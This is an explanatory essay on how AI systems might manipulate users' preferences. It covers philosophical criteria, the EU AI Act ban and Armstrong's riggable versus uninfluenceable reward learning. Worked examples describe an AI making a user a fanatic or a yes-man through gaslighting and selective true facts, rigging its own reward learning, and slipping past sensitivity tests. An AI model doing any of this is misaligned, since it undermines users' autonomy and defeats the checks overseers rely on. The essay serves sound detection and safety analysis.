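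Covertness works as a criterion for manipulation when a recommender steers someone into a long video series and relies on their reluctance to abandon something they have already watched for hours. The viewer believes they are simply interested. The criterion works badly for nagging, because the target knows what is happening. Carroll's scheme would class unwelcome nagging as coercion, but a parent whose child nags for a phone can still refuse to buy it. A chatbot that answered every goodbye with a hurt message would be just as open, and some users would find it hard to leave.

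The covertness criterion can also be too broad, because almost any recommender is covert in some respect. Few people understand how a recommender selects videos, and its designers may not fully understand it either. Asking users whether they noticed the influence doesn't reliably show whether it was covert, because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

If *harm* were the criterion for manipulation, the maths tutor would not count as manipulative, because the students benefit. On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. But manipulation can also benefit people. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers, though an honest way would still have been better. It is also unclear what "better off" means when the influence changes someone's preferences, since Bob before the change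 and Bob after it disagree about which life is better.

Akbulut and colleagues account for beneficial manipulation by distinguishing two harms. *Process harm* is the attempt to subvert a person's reasoning, which manipulation always involves. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that is against their interests. The distinction explains why the teacher did something objectionable even though the student benefited. It doesn't help an investigator identify manipulation, though, because process harm is part of the definition, so the investigator still has to establish that the AI undermined someone's reasoning.

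### Three people who come to love jazz

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann calls a change of values legitimate if the process that produced it was acceptable, whatever the resulting values. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. Her examples are three people who all end up loving jazz.

Jazz bores Daniel, and he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles to concentrate at first, but eventually he comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about its joys. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, reading books about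 jazz and going to concerts.

Ammann thinks Daniel's case differs from Elsa's because Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed its course at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to direct the process or stop it. Finley's case is somewhere in between. Finley did not search for the videos, the company's financial interests shaped the recommendations, and compulsive viewing may have made it harder to stop and reflect. But this is far milder than what happened to Elsa, and Ammann calls the change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

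Daniel's suspicion is what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a *proleptic reason*, a reason based on a value that a person does not yet fully grasp. Proleptic reasons help explain how teaching can change someone's values without manipulating them, since a student may take a music class because they suspect it will be worthwhile. But many children are in class because they have to be, with no such suspicion and little control over the lesson. Ammann accepts that her account is only a starting point, and she still wants to test it on cases that include parenting and education.

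One reader objected that cults are bad at retaining people, which makes Elsa unusual but doesn't affect the argument. More importantly, the same reader pointed out that people who join a new group often pretend to share its values at first and gradually come to hold them. Few of them direct this process, and it is usually harmless. Ammann's account allows for degrees of legitimacy, but if most friendships and workplaces score low, a low score isn't enough to show that something went wrong.

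The reader also tried several simple rules for identifying illegitimate changes to someone's values and found a problem with each. A rule against physically altering the brain would forbid an iron rod through the skull and heroin, but also antidepressants. Patients take antidepressants voluntarily, which may matter, but they might not foresee a drastic side effect. Self-direction at each step doesn't guarantee an acceptable process either. Suppose someone can earn $1 million by taking a pill that makes them 1% more like a mass murderer, and each pill makes them likelier to take the next. They choose every step and nobody stops them from quitting, but the pills gradually remove the wish to quit. Ammann agrees that legitimacy requires more than self-direction.

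Another reader argued that a change could be acceptable without any chance to correct its course. For example, a hanging bridge may be safe only for someone who doesn't stop halfway, and a person's present self and wiser future self might both approve of crossing it. Ammann agreed that people can sometimes benefit from committing themselves. But she doubted that everyone has a single wiser self, and asked how anyone could use that self's approval as a rule without knowing what it would accept. She still favors requiring legitimacy, even though this will sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that makes everyone peaceful, because she thinks giving up the requirement risks much worse.

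A gambler who asks an AI to block betting sites for a year, and to ignore any later pleas, is like the person on the bridge. Most people would see this as self-control. The block restricts the gambler's options in one area but leaves their judgement intact, so they can still regret the arrangement and refuse to renew it. Losing the ability to change course is much more serious when the process also damages the judgement needed to decide whether to do so.

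Ammann also wants AI systems to allow legitimate changes in preferences. An AI that protected Daniel's original indifference to jazz might never play him any, much as initial scoring can lock Bob into old preferences. So a ban on all influence would also fail her test.

### Preferences about being changed

People also have views about which changes to their preferences they would accept. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which Armstrong co-wrote, distinguishes two kinds. A *meta-preference* is a preference about what one's preferences are or will be, such as wanting to be rid of a prejudice. A *preference-change preference* is about how one's preferences change. Ada might have a meta-preference for becoming more patient, and a preference-change preference for doing so by practice rather than through a drug someone slips into her tea.

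Franklin and colleagues cite an argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't correctly understand. By this argument, manipulation and induced addiction are wrong, but learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable. They also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who mildly wishes they cared less about football has not given an AI permission to reduce their interest in it.

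One advantage of this approach is that the person sets the standard, not the designer. Some people would happily let a recommender introduce them to a new passion, as Finley's did, and others would hate the idea. But most people have never considered methods that don't yet exist, and an AI could change their preferences about methods along with the rest. A yes-man would agree to any method the AI proposed. Designers would therefore need to know what Ada thought before the AI influenced her, but relying on that old record would bring back the problem of lock-in.

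### Judging the fanatic and the yes-man

Suppose the AI makes Ada a stamp fanatic by sending her stories about stamps whenever she is most receptive, or makes her a yes-man by pointing out her mistakes until she stops trusting herself. The second tactic, making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on advice, is commonly called gaslighting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes it in a list of tactics that people reasonably call manipulation.

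| Criterion | Stamp fanatic | Yes-man |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if stamps earn a higher score than the garden after the cost of changing her | Yes, if being able to redirect her is worth the cost |
| Intent | Only if the AI plans the change | Only if the AI plans the change |
| Covertness | She sees the stories but not why they arrive when they do | She sees the criticism but may take it for honest help |
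| Harm | A loss by her old preferences, perhaps none by her new ones | Depends on what the AI proposes |
| Damage to judgement | May affect only matters to do with stamps | Affects every decision |
| Self-direction | Little, unless she sought the stories out | Little, unless she chose to defer |
| Ability to change course | Remains if she can still take other interests seriously | Mostly gone, because she would ask the AI whether to change |

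Harm is the least reliable sign of manipulation in either case, because the fanatic may sincerely enjoy her stamps and the yes-man may receive good advice for years. The yes-man's loss of judgement is easier to recognise as manipulation, because recognising it doesn't require a view about which hobby is better. The fanatic's single-mindedness is weaker evidence, since people also become single-minded on their own, so the evidence that the AI manipulated her would have to come mostly from how it selected and timed the stories.

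### Can true facts manipulate?

Manipulation doesn't need falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to stop someone from boarding a plane and tells them about recent crashes, all of them real. An AI could do the same to Ada, who already worries that pesticides kill bees. Every day it shows her a true report of a poisoned hive, but it never shows her hives that died of disease or survived beside treated fields. After a year, she has given up her other interests to campaign against pesticides.

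If Ada now thinks pesticides cause nearly all bee deaths, the AI's selection of reports has probably given her a false belief. If the AI chose the reports for that purpose, it deceived her. A subtler selection might leave her with no false beliefs. She might know that disease kills more hives and still care only about the poisoned ones. Noggle's standard for attention could apply here, but someone would have to decide how much attention the bees deserve. Ada could reply that problems get solved because a few people care about them far more than others do.

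Biology teachers and campaigners also select facts, so selection alone isn't the fault. The teacher selects facts that help pupils judge the question, and an honest campaigner makes it clear which side she is on. The AI manipulates Ada because it selects whatever increases her commitment and she takes the result for a fair sample, so she can't allow for the bias when she judges the evidence.

To check for manipulation, someone could tell Ada how the AI selected the reports and show her the ones it left out. If her commitment then fades, it depended on her not knowing. If it survives, manipulation is less likely but still possible, since a year of reading about poisoned hives may have left her unable to weigh the other reports fairly.

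### Deference that someone asks for

Ada might go beyond delegating her choice of pension fund and tell the AI that she is tired of making decisions and will do whatever it suggests. This isn't manipulation under Carroll's scheme, because nothing about it is covert and she has agreed to it.

However, Ada's agreement covers only what she understood when she gave it, and Elsa may have agreed to her first meetings with the cult too. It therefore matters whether Ada can still recognise a bad suggestion and withdraw. If the AI answers each of her doubts by reminding her of her past mistakes, it has started to manipulate her, whatever she agreed to at the beginning. If the AI caused the self-doubt that led her to ask, her request is a product of manipulation.

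Ada could also lose the ability to withdraw through lack of practice, even if the AI only ever gives her good advice. DeepMind's definition wouldn't count this as manipulation, because nobody set out to undermine her reasoning. A definition based on damage to her judgement might, but it would then also apply to an honest accountant whose client forgets how to read a balance sheet. It seems better to call this dependence, and to reserve "manipulation" for cases where the influence on what she wants works because her judgement is failing. A designer should worry about dependence too, since it leaves Ada open to manipulation later.

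### What EU law prohibits

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans some manipulative systems outright. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
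3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the techniques, the distortion and the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

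The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI doesn't require intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers widened the original proposal to include systems that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour. The Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, gives the example of an AI that learns manipulative techniques from its training data. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions.

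The influence doesn't have to be covert either, because the ban also protects people who notice it but can't resist it. The ban could therefore cover the chatbot that acts hurt when users say goodbye, if it did enough harm. Giving accurate information doesn't automatically exempt a system, because the Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision.

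The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it have applied only since 2 August 2026, so there is little enforcement practice to learn from. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), most member states saw no need to change the list of banned practices. The Commission thought the most harmful AI companions and addictive designs might already fall under Article 5, and promised to monitor both.

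In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the bans apply from 2 December 2026 and the 2025 guidelines don't cover them. The bans don't deal with changes to what a user wants.

The ban on manipulation can apply even when the victim reports no harm, because its wording doesn't require a complaint and harm to others counts. If Ada spends her savings on stamps, a court could find significant financial harm even if she is pleased with the collection. If her campaign for the bees leads her to attack a farmer, the farmer is harmed. But if the AI only turns a happy gardener into a happy stamp collector, the fourth condition probably isn't met, even though DeepMind's researchers would find process harm. The Commission's guidelines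 expressly exempt manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm.

The yes-man is a harder case for the law. Her ability to make informed decisions is badly impaired, but if the AI has so far proposed only sensible things, a regulator would have to argue that significant harm is reasonably likely later. It could instead argue that losing the ability to decide for oneself is already a significant harm, since the Commission describes protecting autonomy as one purpose of the ban. But Article 5 lists impaired decision-making and significant harm as separate conditions, and if the impairment always counted as the harm, the harm condition would add very little.

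## Testing whether the result depends on the AI's own scoring rule

Most of these criteria require examining how the AI influenced Ada or what the influence did to her. Armstrong's *sensitivity test* focuses on the AI's reward function instead. Engineers alter the function in ways that should not matter, then check whether the person ends up with different values.

The idea behind the test is that manipulation takes effort aimed at a particular result. Ada is unlikely to become a stamp fanatic by chance, so an AI that scores highest when she is one has to work to make her one. With a slightly different reward function, it would work just as hard to make her something else. Armstrong informally calls this capacity to steer towards a result *optimisation power*. If the AI is only learning what Ada already wants, the answer depends on Ada, and a small change in the AI's scoring shouldn't affect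 it. Armstrong therefore calls a reward-learning process honest if the person's final values don't depend sensitively on the values the AI started with. (A reward-learning process is the procedure by which an AI works out from evidence which reward function it should maximise.)

He gives no detailed procedure, but engineers could run the test like this:

1. Write the AI's objective as a list of candidate utility functions, each of which counts only if the person agrees to it.
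2. Run the AI and record the person's values at the end.
3. Alter the numbers of one candidate without altering the preferences it describes.
4. Run the AI again from the same starting point and compare the person's final values.

### Why adding a constant should change nothing

Neither adding a constant to a utility function (*translation*) nor multiplying it by a positive number (*rescaling*) changes the tastes it describes.

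If engineers add a constant c to one candidate v in Armstrong's formula, the total changes from R to R + c · Iᵥ, where the switch Iᵥ is 1 if the person agrees to v and 0 otherwise. On average, each policy gains c times the probability that the person agrees to v under that policy. If the AI can't affect that probability, every policy gains the same amount and the best policy remains the best. If the AI can affect it, the engineers have in effect offered the AI a reward of c for getting the person to agree.

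Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if its expected probability, at every point in the AI's history, is the same whichever policy the AI follows. An event can be unriggable even if the AI doesn't know whether it will happen. If Ada has a one-in-four chance of wanting coins and the AI can't change that, adding 3 to the coin score raises every policy's expected score by 0.75.

A household robot in Armstrong's *Reward function learning: the value function* (2018) can illustrate both cases. It earns 1 point for cooking two pizzas if its job is cooking, or 0.5 for washing up a mud splatter if its job is washing, and it loses 0.05 for each turn it stays active. The robot can operate the levers that determine which job counts. Its best plan is to cook the pizzas and then set its job to cooking, for a total of 0.8. Setting the job to washing and cleaning up the mud would earn only 0.35.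 If engineers added 1 point whenever the job was washing, that plan would earn 1.35 and the robot would switch to it. But if the owner had set the job and the robot couldn't reach the levers, the extra point wouldn't change its behavior, because the owner's choice of job would determine whether the robot received it.

Armstrong compares this to the difference between looking up what is right on a read-only list and on a list the AI can also edit.

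### Why rescaling is less safe

Suppose the AI can't influence Ada, but has to order supplies before it learns whether she wants a garden or a coin collection. Both are equally likely, and supplies for the wrong hobby are worth nothing. Garden supplies are worth 5 if she wants them, so 2.5 on average, and coin supplies are worth 8, so 4 on average. The AI therefore orders coin supplies. If the engineers double the garden's numbers, garden supplies are worth 5 on average and the AI orders those instead, although it hasn't manipulated anybody.

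If the AI could find out what Ada wants before ordering, it would order the right supplies at either scale. Rescaling is therefore as harmless as translation only if the AI knows which utility function applies before it acts. Even then, the engineers must rescale any separate penalty for effort, or the AI may stop doing a job it used to do because the penalty now outweighs the utility gained.

The same problem arises in ethics when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes work by Armstrong with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill. Suppose someone is nearly certain that only average welfare matters, but thinks total welfare might. If they add up the expected scores, the total view can determine the choice whenever populations are large, because its scores grow with the population. The group compared several ways of putting utility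 functions on a common scale and found none clearly best in every respect.

### Running the test on Ada

Ada's AI can score 5 points from her garden, 9 from stamps or 8 from coins. It loses 2 points if it makes her a fanatic, or 1 if it makes her a yes-man. Suppose at first that it can only make fanatics. Its best option is to make her a stamp fanatic, which scores 7. The engineers then add 3 to the coin score and run the AI again. Making her a coin fanatic now scores 9, so Ada ends up devoted to coins instead. She was the same person at the start of both runs, and the extra 3 points didn't reflect any change in her tastes, so the test has detected the AI's influence.

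If the AI can also make a yes-man, doing so is the best plan in both runs. It scores 8 before the alteration, when the AI proposes stamps, and 10 afterwards, when it proposes coins. Ada ends up agreeing to whatever the AI proposes in both runs, so comparing her final dispositions reveals no difference. Armstrong himself raised this objection, noting that an AI would aim to make a yes-man under many different reward functions, so altering the reward function doesn't expose the manipulation.

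| Plan | Original scores | Coins + 3 | Garden + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Ada her garden | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Make a stamp fanatic | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Make a coin fanatic | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Make a yes-man | 8 | 10 | 8 |

But the objection depends on which score the engineers alter. If they add 4 to the garden's score, the AI can get 9 by leaving Ada alone but only 8 by making her a yes-man, because changing her still lowers its score. Ada therefore remains a gardener in this run, whereas she became a yes-man in the original one, and the test detects the difference. Engineers who don't know what Ada originally wanted could raise the score of each thing she might have wanted, one at a time.

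This would fail if Ada could agree to several goals at once, which Armstrong's formula allows. A yes-man who agreed to all three would be worth 22 − 1 = 21, compared with 5 for leaving Ada alone. Raising the garden's score would raise both totals equally, so the AI would make Ada a yes-man however much the engineers added. This would also fail if Ada's original goal were missing from the list of candidates.

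### Checking what the yes-man ends up doing

Another possible repair is to record which goal Ada finally pursues as well as her disposition. Armstrong's post doesn't consider this. In the original run she is a yes-man who collects stamps. After the engineers add 3 to coins, she is a yes-man who collects coins. The change of goal reveals the AI's influence even though her disposition is the same. If the AI couldn't affect what she agreed to, she would be gardening in both runs.

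If Ada can agree to everything at once, the engineers have to lower a score rather than raise one, because a yes-man who already pursues all three goals will still pursue all three when coins are worth 3 more. If the engineers subtract 9 from the score for coins, the AI loses a point when she agrees to coins, so it stops proposing them.

The repaired test works better with translation (adding a constant) than with rescaling (multiplying by a constant). When the AI had to order supplies without knowing Ada's wishes, doubling the garden's numbers changed which hobby it pursued on her behalf. A test that records the goal pursued could therefore give a false positive for manipulation. Adding a constant to the garden's numbers wouldn't have changed what the AI ordered.

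The repaired test can't distinguish a yes-man whom the AI produced from a person who freely delegated a decision, as Ada did with her pension fund. If engineers add 3 to the score for one fund, the AI may choose that fund, and the test will detect a change. This reveals a fault, because the AI is choosing her pension fund based on a meaningless number, but the AI didn't make her defer to it. To tell whether the AI had caused her deference, someone would have to know how willing she was to defer before the AI influenced her.

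The timing of the check matters too, because reliance on an AI can build up over many messages. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser that earns reward from a person's approval. It measures reliance as the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each message can close part of the remaining gap to full reliance, and reliance fades when the adviser stops building it. If each message closed a tenth of the gap and reliance didn't fade, ten messages would raise it from 0 to about 65%.

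In this model, a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Ada's AI could spend months giving her good gardening advice before it proposed stamps. If the engineers ended both runs during those months, they would find her gardening each time, and the repaired test would miss her growing reliance. A short test can also miss behaviour that appears only in longer use. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best policy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. Oberman models only how much of the advice people follow, and leaves changes in what they want to future work.

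### How large the alteration should be

If the AI can make only fanatics, stamps lead coins by 1 point. Adding 0.9 points to the score for coins doesn't change the AI's choice, but adding 1.1 reverses it. So if nothing changes between two runs, the AI may be unable to influence Ada, or the adjustment may have been smaller than the gap between the AI's plans. Engineers usually won't know how large that gap is.

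They could make the alteration large enough to guarantee that it exceeds the gap. Suppose Ada can agree to only one goal at a time, every goal scores between 0 and M, and changing her subtracts at most C from the score. If the AI is able to give her a particular goal, adding more than M + C to that goal's score makes it the best one for the AI to give her. In Ada's case, M is 9 and C is 2, so adding anything above 11 is enough.

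A large alteration can also cause manipulation that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If changing Ada in any way lowered the AI's reward by 5, the AI would leave her alone, because it would get only 4 from making her a stamp collector and 5 from her garden. But if the engineers added 3 to the reward for coins, the AI would get 6 from making her a coin collector and would therefore change her. The test would show that the AI is able to manipulate Ada, although it had no reason to under its actual reward function. That is still useful to know, because the loss of reward from changing her could shrink as the AI learns more about her weaknesses.

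Normalization may also remove the alteration before it affects the AI. One method in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* shifts and rescales each utility function so that the AI's best achievable expected score is 1 and its worst is 0. If the engineers add 3 to coins before this step, the step removes the 3. On this scale, Ada's garden, stamps and coins would all be worth 1, so the AI would have no reason to make her a fanatic.

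The AI could still have a reason to make her a yes-man if it didn't yet know which hobby would be worth 9 and which 3. If the worst score is 0, each hobby's expected score of 6 becomes 1 on the common scale, so a hobby that turns out to be worth 9 scores 1.5. Waiting to learn which hobby that is and then proposing it is better than the garden if changing her lowers the score by less than 0.5 on the common scale. To detect this incentive, the engineers would have to make their alterations after the conversion.

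### Measuring optimisation power directly

Armstrong turned to sensitivity partly because optimisation power is hard to define. With a good definition, engineers could look for optimisation power spent on changing Ada without altering any rewards. They might then detect a yes-man too, since producing one also takes optimisation towards a particular result.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers one candidate, which measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If we assume the mouse moves at random, we give each direction a probability of 0.5. If we assume it seeks the cheese imperfectly, we give the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8 and the other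 direction 0.2. The score is the average improvement in the natural logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does, which is 0.19 here. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Adding a constant to the goal's utility function or rescaling it doesn't change this score, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues also extend the measure to unknown goals, such as when someone suspects a recommender of influencing users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction.

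The measure could detect an AI that was turning Ada into a yes-man. Suppose each day the AI can either make a remark that undermines her confidence or say something neutral. If it always makes the undermining remark, it gets the maximum score for a goal that depends on her confidence, whichever hobby it later proposes. However, the measure gives the same score to a system that consistently works against a goal as to one that consistently works towards it, so an AI that always protected Ada's confidence would score just as high unless the engineers added a sign to show the direction, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest. Even with a sign, the measure would flag the maths tutor, as the incentive diagram did.

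*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that definitions of this kind, which rely only on behaviour, are too permissive unless carefully qualified. It accepts that the rule about goals a system can't affect may exclude some absurd cases, such as a stone that wants cheese, but argues that the rule depends on what counts as affecting a goal. The same problem would arise with Ada, because engineers would need to decide which of the AI's many small effects on her count as affecting her values.

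### Running the AI again

The sensitivity test needs at least two runs, and raising and lowering each of ten candidate goals would take twenty more. Ada can take part in only one run, because the AI may have changed her by the end. Engineers could use a simulated Ada, but the simulation might leave out the weakness that the AI would exploit in the real one. They could instead give different versions of the AI to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the groups, but this would expose some users to an AI with an extra reason to manipulate them. Training also involves chance, so two copies trained on the same reward function might influence people differently. The engineers would need several copies of each version to distinguish these chance differences from the effect of altering the reward function.

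The engineers also need to know how the objective breaks down into candidate goals, because the combined reward function alone doesn't reveal whether a learning process is riggable. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes this point, calling a process riggable if its expected result depends on the AI's own policy. The paper also proves that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the AI to choose a policy that is certain to be worse under all of them.

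A chatbot trained on users' ratings has no list of candidate goals to alter. Engineers could add a bonus whenever a user approves of an answer about coins. But even an honest chatbot might then talk about coins more often, so new interest in coins among its users would be weak evidence of manipulation.

The test also assumes that an honest AI has a stable answer to find. In *Reward learning summary* (2017), Armstrong describes human values as underdefined and says that settling them is more like defining them than discovering them. In a discussion under *Reward function learning: the learning process* (2018), he says that when an AI asks a person about their preferences, the AI learns about the person, the person learns about themselves, and the person forms new preferences. He thinks these effects can't be cleanly separated, and that no clear concept distinguishes manipulating someone from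 helping them sort out what they want.

Suppose Ada has never thought about hobbies, and the AI has time to ask her about either stamps or coins, but not both. She may become interested in whichever one it asks about. Adding 3 to the coin score could change which question it asks, and so which hobby she takes up. The test would correctly detect that the AI influenced her, but few people would call one honest question manipulation. Armstrong expects most learning from human feedback to be riggable to some extent. He suggests that designers might accept a little of this in exchange for other benefits, and leaves how to measure and limit it to further research.

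## Testing whether the AI can steer what it learns about the person

Engineers could examine how the AI learns what Ada wants, instead of altering the AI's scores and comparing how she turns out. If the AI's choices can shift what it expects to learn, it can steer what it learns towards whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, warned that an agent that will later learn new values has a motive to manipulate the learning, because the new values may conflict with its current ones. Five years later, Armstrong and colleagues studied a system that learns its reward function while pursuing it. Even without existing values to protect, this system has an incentive to influence people's feedback, because it scores higher if it learns a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

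### Reading a coin or turning it over

Suppose someone has tossed a coin and left it on a rock, and the AI's job depends on which side is up. The AI can become certain of its job by looking, but it can't choose which side it will see. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the probability of heads, averaged over what the AI might see, is still 50%. This property is called *conservation of expected evidence*, and all genuine learning has it.

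If the AI can pick up the coin, it can put it down heads up, and the average rises to 100%. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), Armstrong's plain-language account of the research, uses the coin to show how easily learning is confused with manipulating what is learned. The rule "Start at 50–50 and update on the last thing you saw" describes both an AI that only looks at the coin and one that places it heads up.

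A reward-learning process takes everything the AI has done and observed and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. The process is riggable if the expected result depends on the AI's policy, as it does when the AI can turn the coin over. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the AI's control fix the result, so the AI's observations only reveal it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the AI still has a kind of influence over some unriggable processes.

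In symbols, let h be a complete history, the full list of the AI's actions and observations. The process ρ gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ). Averaging the reward functions by these probabilities gives the expected reward function for that history:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R, added up over every R

Let g be any partial history, π the AI's policy from then on, and ξ its *prior*, meaning the probabilities it starts with for what the world is like. The process is unriggable if, for every g, this sum is the same whatever π is:

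Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) · e(h), added up over every h

The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns reward functions directly to possible worlds μ, in such a way that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ), added up over every μ

Here the AI's history matters only as evidence about which world the AI is in. Both conditions depend on ξ, so the same procedure can pass with one set of beliefs and fail with another.

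### A child asks for career advice

The main example in the 2020 research is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives 10 points and the doctor's gives 1, so the child scores more if the answer is "banker". Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents are likely to say.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The process is |
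|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the world, and asking either of them reveals it. But if the child knows that they disagree and what each will say, the child can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

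When all four combinations are equally likely, the child can't improve the odds of banking by choosing which parent to ask. But no fact about the world settles the right career in advance. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking, so if a fact did settle the career, banking would have to be right in every world where she would say "banker", including this one. By the same reasoning about the father, medicine would have to be right in this world too. They can't both be right, so the right career in this world depends on which parent the child asks.

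New information can easily upset this balance. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), Armstrong imagines that the child finds a parent's diary before asking. Suppose the mother's diary raises the chance that she will say "banker" to 80%, while the chance that the father will say it stays at 50%. Asking her is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 on average, compared with 5.5 for asking him, so the process has become riggable. An AI that keeps learning about people will keep finding information that, like the diary, changes what it expects them to say.

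The balance survives new information if both answers have the same cause. In Armstrong's example, a ghost possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives its own opinion. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but reading the ghost's diary would shift the odds equally for both parents. Armstrong and his co-authors prove more generally that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. That set may need to include worlds that could never exist, so the proof doesn't show that the AI is learning about anything real.

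### What an unriggable process still allows

A chess example shows how badly an unriggable process can go wrong. A coin toss decides whether the AI plays white or black, and normally the AI gets the reward function for the side it plays. White's function gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise, while black's gives 0 if white wins and 1 otherwise. Before the toss, the AI can swap the two functions, so that it gets black's when it plays white and white's when it plays black.

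The chance of ending up with white's reward function is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI makes the swap and throws the game, which is the opposite of what its designers wanted.

The AI has to make the swap before the toss. If it already knew which reward function it was going to get, swapping would change the expected result, and the process would count as riggable. The equivalent for a person would be an influence that the AI set up before it knew what she wanted and that reversed her wishes, whatever they were.

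An AI can also gain by making the answer random. *Uninfluenceable agents*, an earlier post by Armstrong, describes agents that randomise their own preferences when the real learning is slow or incomplete. The AI that had to order garden or coin supplies before learning which Ada wanted could average at most 4. If it could get Ada to toss a coin and want whatever came up, it would always order correctly and average (5 + 8) / 2 = 6.5. Each hobby would still have a 50% chance, so the process would pass the test for riggability, but half the time Ada would end up wanting something she hadn't wanted before.

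An uninfluenceable process avoids both problems, but it may still learn the wrong thing. Armstrong illustrates this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI has to learn whether humans prefer cake or death. If it asks a guard at random and believes the answer, its learning is uninfluenceable because it can't change what either guard says. But half the time it will ask the liar, and so give people death instead of cake.

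Finding out which guard is honest and then asking only him is riggable, unlike the careless procedure, even though it seems much better. Suppose the AI is almost sure which guard is honest, expects him to say "cake", and finds death easier to supply. Because the rule commits the AI to nothing until it is certain and has asked, it can put off the question forever or use the time to force the honest guard to say "death".

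### When an AI accepts a certain loss

A riggable process can make an AI act against every goal it might have. In the example of the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", suppose that asking the mother now loses the child 1 point under either reward function. Asking the father then scores 10 under the banker's function and asking the mother scores 9, while under the doctor's function they score 1 and 0. Asking the father scores higher under both functions, but the parent's answer decides which function applies. The child would therefore get 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, so it asks the mother.

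Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*: every outcome the AI's policy could produce scores lower, under every candidate reward function, than every outcome of some other policy. They prove that an AI with an unriggable learning process and an optimal policy never does this.

A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a loss, but engineers could make it do so by *relabelling* the rewards, which means replacing each candidate with a different reward function and leaving the rest of the process alone. The replacement has to respect mixtures, so that an equal mix of two old functions becomes an equal mix of the two new ones. Under the theorem mentioned earlier, a process is riggable exactly when some such relabelling makes the AI's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

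The proof constructs the relabelling. For the parents, without the extra penalty, these numbers would do:

| Replacement reward function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| When the answer is "banker" | 1 | 2 |
| When the answer is "doctor" | −1 | 0 |

In each row, asking the father is better by 1. But the mother's answer selects the top row and the father's selects the bottom one, so the child compares 1 with 0 and asks the mother. The general proof uses the same construction at the last point where the AI's choice of action can shift what it expects to learn. If the child's choice couldn't shift what it expects to learn, it would always ask the father for the extra point.

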